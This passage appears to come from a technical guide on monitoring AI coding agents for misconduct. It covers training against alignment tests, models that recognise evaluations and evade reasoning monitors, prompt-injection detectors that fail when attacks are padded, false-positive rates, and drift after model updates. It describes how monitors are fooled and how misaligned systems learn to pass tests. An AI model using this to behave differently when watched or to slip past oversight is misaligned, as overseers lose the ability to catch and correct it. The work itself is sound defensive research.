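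Small differences also multiply over a long session. If each step is 1.1 times as likely under the policy as under the trusted source, a monitor that scores single steps gives each one only 0.524. Over 100 steps, the ratio for the session is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A loss that occurs in one trusted session in 10 million could occur in one policy session in about 725. To keep the session's ratio below 20, the ratio per step would have to average less than about 1.03.

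Scoring whole sessions would reveal the larger ratio in principle, but harmless differences in style also accumulate and could push an honest agent's ratio past 20. Limiting the ratio between session summaries would reduce this problem, but the guarantee would cover only harm that shows up in the summary.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Developers can use a detector to decide whether to keep a finished model, or they can train the model until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why the two have different effects. In its example, developers have many ideas for training an AI system, but only 10% of the resulting systems are aligned (they do what the developers intend). 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test.

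If the developers use the test only at the end and discard every system that fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing system is aligned:

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 900 : 900.

The chance is therefore 50%. About 18% of systems pass, so the developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose training penalises failing the test. The example assumes that any misaligned system that fails is only a small parameter change away from a misaligned one that passes. Training will probably make that change, since it removes the penalty without altering the system's goals. Nearly every system then passes, and the chance that a passing one is aligned stays at about 10%.

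The post compares this to offering a prize for speaking French. If Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase, a correct answer is good evidence that they speak French. If Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, people who speak no French can look up the translation, so a correct answer is weak evidence.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that training on a test is sometimes better. Training may make the test less informative but also make more systems aligned, for example by encouraging honesty early, before a system can fake it. Whether this helps depends on which effect is larger. The third row of the table illustrates such a case with invented figures.

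| Situation | Aligned before the test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test used only at the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training on the test teaches only how to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training on the test also makes more systems aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Weak test used at the end, alignment rare | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |

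The last row is based on an objection, which the original post accepts, that saving the test for the end helps very little if aligned systems are rare and the test is weak. Several independent tests together could be much stronger, but tests that share blind spots would add less.

The 50% figure also assumes that the developers' ideas succeed or fail independently, which is very unrealistic according to the reply. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that 20% of their systems will be aligned and a 50% chance that none will. The average is still 10%. If they keep training systems until one passes, one eventually will in either case. The passing system has a 69% chance of being aligned in the first case and no chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 35%. A long run of failures should make the developers suspect that none of their ideas work, and they should use it to decide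 which ideas to abandon.

Developers usually fall somewhere between the two methods, because they use one version's test results to decide how to train the next. The original post acknowledges this and says that developers can overfit to a validation test this way, but that this causes far less trouble than training on the test directly.

A provenance discriminator may also be a much weaker test than the one in the example. The distance-based detectors in Pan and colleagues' experiments did little better than guessing on some tasks. Passing such a detector would be almost no evidence of alignment, even if the developers had never used its score in training.

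### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, including their reliance on written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

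Astra is not a pure imitator, so these results do not refute Cohen and Hutter, but they do suggest that developers should not assume a model behaves the same way in recorded tests as in use. The risk is greatest for a company that trains its discriminator on staged sessions, because the agent may behave unusually well in the sessions that are supposed to represent its normal behaviour. Recording ordinary traffic would give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested.

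Mowshowitz says that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts by such models at sabotage or escape. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

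## Testing the monitor before release and keeping it valid

Before release, the coding company should first find out what its discriminator's score depends on, then measure false positives on harmless live sessions, and finally measure detection on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody used in development. This order saves work, because a monitor that mostly responds to comment length will fail the first test and need rebuilding before the other tests can give useful results. All three steps assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which an adaptive policy may not do.

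### What the score depends on

In the first test, testers take sessions that the discriminator has not trained on, change one thing unrelated to conduct, and compare the scores. They might rewrite every message in the same style, delete the comments, or convert the log to another format. They should also shuffle the words and commands. If harmful sessions still rank above harmless ones after shuffling, the monitor relies mostly on vocabulary, not the order of events.

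*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses simulated security logs for comparisons of this kind. Each experiment changes one property, and some of the altered datasets keep all the original events and only add new ones. Any difference in alarms must come from the change.

A prompt's format alone can greatly affect whether a detector flags it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection on 333 harmless prompts, each altered in three ways: wrapped in JSON (a common data format), padded with other text, or given an official-looking prefix. Three detectors that Shire and Kim had trained flagged 78% to 81% of the altered prompts. The originals were already difficult, because they came from a collection in which the same detectors flagged 38% to 47% of prompts.

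Length can matter as much. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied agents hijacked by instructions hidden in a tool's output (indirect prompt injection). Some of their detectors treated short outputs as suspicious. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each hidden instruction, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack the agent.

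A monitor can rely on features unrelated to misconduct even if masking one of them does not change its score. In the same study, a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of its benign training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. Yet removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words also differed between benign and attacked sessions. Testers should therefore run a word-counting classifier on their own test set. If it does nearly as well as the monitor, the test set cannot show that the monitor recognises misconduct.

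A monitor may also respond to what the user asked for instead of what the agent did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flagged a large share of sessions in which the agent was about to refuse a harmful request. Testers can check for this with pairs of sessions that contain the same request, where the agent complies in one and declines in the other.

### False positives on harmless live sessions

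The false-positive rate measured on trusted data can be far below the true rate, as in the four-behaviour world. The company should therefore run the monitor on the agent's real work, at first without acting on the flags.

This measurement takes little work when harm is rare, because reviewers need to read only the flagged sessions. If the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 live sessions and reviewers find that one was harmful, the false-positive rate is about 1%. The few harmful sessions the monitor missed barely change this rate.

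The company should report the false-positive rate separately for harmless work that looks like misconduct. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, false positives in production are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. For example, an engineer dealing with an outage may request emergency access and open many production systems within minutes.

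Testers cannot rely on inventing such cases. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but left many on the public ones. Shire and Kim found no threshold that lowered the false-positive rate on the public prompts to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or above.

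*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers Google's work on detecting cyber misuse, reports a test of false alarms on a kind of work that the developers had not tuned for. One of its sets of harmless prompts had no coding prompts in the validation data and only coding prompts in the test data. The coding company could do something similar by tuning on application code and testing on server configuration.

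### Choosing which acts count

Before measuring detection, testers must decide what the monitor should detect. "Intentionally misaligned" describes an agent's beliefs and aims, and a session's record may not reveal either. Suppose an agent switches off a login check while debugging and never restores it. Most people would call the act misaligned if the agent's written reasoning mentions wanting a way back in, but without that remark it could be a careless mistake.

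This ambiguity undermines adversarial testing. A team trying to get sessions past the monitor would start by removing the incriminating reasoning. Testers would then be unable to agree whether the sessions that got through contained anything the monitor should have caught.

Testers should list the observable acts that count as cases to detect, such as "a login check is off at the end of the session, and the user neither asked for this nor was told about it". They can verify such acts from the files and messages. An honest mistake that results in a listed act counts, which is reasonable because it leaves the same security hole. A bad intention that leads to none of the listed acts does not count.

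### Misbehaviour left out of development

The detection test should use kinds of misbehaviour that were left out of training, feature selection and threshold setting entirely, because new examples of a familiar kind are too easy a test. Yang and colleagues divide their benchmark into three categories: violations of safety rules and permissions; sycophancy and bias; and specification gaming, which includes reward hacking. A team could develop its monitor using two of these categories, test it on the third, and then rotate them.

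A provenance discriminator needs two versions of this test, because its score depends on what the policy did in the training sample. In the first, someone outside the development team hides examples of the act, at a known rate, among the policy sessions used to train the discriminator, much as physicists hid simulated particles among ordinary collisions. The developers train the discriminator without knowing about these examples, and the test measures how highly it ranks new ones. This shows whether the discriminator can find an existing habit. In the second version, the act appears only in the test, which shows whether the discriminator can flag a new habit. There is little theoretical reason to expect it to succeed at this.

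### The audit of detectors for hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents, including those of TraceAegis, DriftNet and TrajAD. In test sets that contained both normal and abnormal cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. No evaluation varied this share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. Only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

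The researchers then calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. They set the thresholds of the trained detectors to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train, is a published prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request.

| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
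|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and simple behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 76% | None in 825 sessions | At least 77% |

At the coding company's base rate, the first detector would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every real one. Its precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. When 2% of sessions were attacks, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard cases.

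Unfamiliar tools reversed the ranking of the detectors. The researchers simulated such tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names at test time. With every name hidden, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the logistic regression's from 0.879 to 0.787. A simpler model that never used tool names stayed at 0.830, above both. The neural network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

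The main cause was that the network represented each unfamiliar tool by an "unknown" symbol that never appeared in its training data, where every tool was known. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training largely fixed the problem. With all the names hidden, the network then had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-positive rate of at most 7%.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo was learnable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and labels, and the study does not show which difference caused the failure.

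AlignmentCheck transferred to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930. But with Llama 3.3 it flagged 17% of benign sessions there, which gives a precision of 9.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged 3.8% of AgentDojo's benign sessions but 31% of AgentDrift's harmless ones.

These detectors learned from labelled attacks or followed a prompt, and none was a provenance discriminator. But a discriminator trained on one company's sessions could fail in the same way at another company, because it also learns whatever separates its two training samples.

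### How little a small test proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 50 planted cases of test tampering. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n when m is small.

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

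| Planted cases | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The cases must also be independent. If the testers made 50 sessions from five scripts, and all the versions of a script tend to succeed or fail together, they have closer to five trials, and the upper limit is 45%. The limit applies only to misconduct like the cases they planted, however many they use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and the same advice applies here.

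Live traffic is a poor source of evidence about the harmful sessions a monitor misses. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 3 harmful sessions among the roughly 99,000 it did not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged sessions to expect to find one harmful one. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure missed cases on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

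Planted cases should go through the whole review process, not only the first monitor. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, but this is weak evidence of how much the monitor catches if employees notice only obvious cases.

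Losses compound across the stages of monitoring. If a company monitors 95% of sessions, its monitor flags 90% of planted cases, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they see, only 51% of harmful sessions lead to any action.

### When harmless behaviour changes

A model update, a new tool or a new group of users can raise the number of alarms without any increase in harm. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for probes that read a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold.

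Across 18 tests of 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one, where detection also dropped from 74% to 37%. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which at the coding company would mean about 15,000 false flags a day instead of 1,000. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. It stays the same when an update raises every score equally, even if many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

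The researchers' check for this needs no new labels. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores on stored harmless prompts, before (0) and after (1) the update, and estimates how much the false-positive rate at threshold t has changed:

Q((t − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((t − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, a threshold of 2.33 goes from flagging 1% of harmless prompts to flagging about 4.8%. Across many layers of the models, the check identified 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified 2%. Simply counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

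Updating the agent would not change the scores that a discriminator reading only commands gives to stored sessions, because the sessions and the discriminator stay the same. The company would therefore have to run the new agent on the stored tasks and score the new sessions. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) goes further for classifiers that depend on a model's internal representations, recommending that developers retrain them with every model update.

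### Recalibrating and retraining safely

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using harmless examples processed by the new model. Shire and Kim tried this in nine cases, and each time the false-positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. Detection did not always recover. After the update that raised false positives the most, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% originally.

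The examples used to set the threshold must all be harmless. A 1% threshold on 1,000 examples lets ten of them score above it. When the researchers mixed in ten high-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose until only those ten scored above it, and the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Retraining on recent sessions carries a similar risk. Suppose trusted engineers omit a security check in 0.1% of sessions and the agent omits it in 1%. The ratio of 10 gives a suspicion score of 0.91, below the flagging threshold of 0.95. The company then replaces half of its trusted set with recent unflagged agent sessions, which raises the trusted set's fault rate to 0.55%. If the next version of the agent omits the check in 3% of sessions, the original trusted set would give a score of 0.97 and a flag. The refreshed set gives 0.85, so the monitor does not flag the fault even though it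 has become three times as common.

The company should therefore add a session to the trusted set only after someone has read it to check for the listed acts, and should keep the original set for comparison. It should also test every retrained monitor on all the misconduct that earlier versions caught.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a maintenance procedure that includes such a safeguard. Their system adds small probes that estimate when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong.

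1. An alarm sounds when the probes' estimates suggest more errors than usual.
2. The developers label a sample of recent traffic and update the probes on part of it.
3. They test the update on labelled examples that it has not used.
4. They accept it only if it catches nearly as much harm as before the change and blocks little more harmless content.
5. If no update passes, they label more data, and when the labelling budget runs out they retrain the classifier itself.

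The researchers introduced ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data, ten times each. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of the 100 cases within the labelling budget, and in 87 when labelling was limited only by the amount of available data. In a separate detection test, the alarm sounded in every run, but usually not until the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. The coding company could not rely on such an alarm to detect tampering that rises from one session in 10,000 to one in 100.

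### A schedule and a record of flags

The coding company might use the following schedule. The intervals are only suggestions, and a company with less traffic would need longer ones.

| When | Check | Trigger for recalibration or investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Flag rate, overall and by type of work | A rise or fall well beyond normal variation |
| Weekly | Planted cases sent through the whole review process | A miss of a kind that the monitor used to catch |
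| Before any change to the model, its instructions or its tools | New agent on stored tasks, with a person checking the results | False-positive rate at least doubles or halves |
| When a new group of users arrives | Separate false-positive rate for that group | Rate more than twice the overall one |
| Every three months | Style and format tests, and a new kind of left-out misbehaviour | Detection below the level the company promised |

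With 1,000 flags a day, chance alone would typically move the count by about 32, so a rise of 100 deserves attention. A team with 100 sessions a day expects one flag, so a second is very weak evidence of a change. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a common measure of change raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. Making the test stricter to allow for many simultaneous comparisons reduced false alarms but often caused it to miss real changes. Teams with few sessions should therefore pool several days of data.

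To interpret a change in the flag rate, the company needs a record of what reviewers found. An entry might read: "Agent version 7, monitor version 3, score 0.97. The agent deleted two failing tests at the user's request and told the user. A reviewer judged the deletion harmless three hours later." If flags double after a product launch and reviewers attribute most of the new ones to the launch, the company should recalibrate the monitor. If most of the new flags are for deletions that nobody requested, it should investigate the agent.

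A second reviewer should judge a sample of the flags without seeing the first verdict. When Shire and Kim did this for 200 prompts in *PIDS-Bench*, the two reviewers disagreed about harmlessness only once. Agreement on long agent sessions could easily be lower.

### Checklist for judging another team's monitor

| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The observable acts that the monitor should catch | The only definition is "misaligned behaviour" |
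| Scores for pairs of sessions that differ only in style, format or length | The team tested a single change |
| The result of a word-counting classifier on the same test set | It nearly matches the monitor |
| False-positive rate on harmless live sessions, by type of work | The rate comes from trusted demonstrations |
| Precision at the share of harmful sessions expected in use | The test set was half attacks |
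| Detection on whole kinds of misbehaviour left out of development, with the number of independent cases | "No misses", with no count |
| Results with unfamiliar tools and on your own agent's sessions | All results come from the benchmark used in training |
| Share of sessions monitored, share of planted cases that reviewers escalate, and the delay before they do | Only the first monitor's detection rate |
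| Any use of the score in training or choosing the agent | Nobody kept track |
| False-positive and detection rates since the agent's last update | Only AUROC |
| Who read the sessions most recently added to the trusted set | The team adds everything that raised no flag |
| The reviewers' findings for the last 100 flags | No causes recorded for false alarms |
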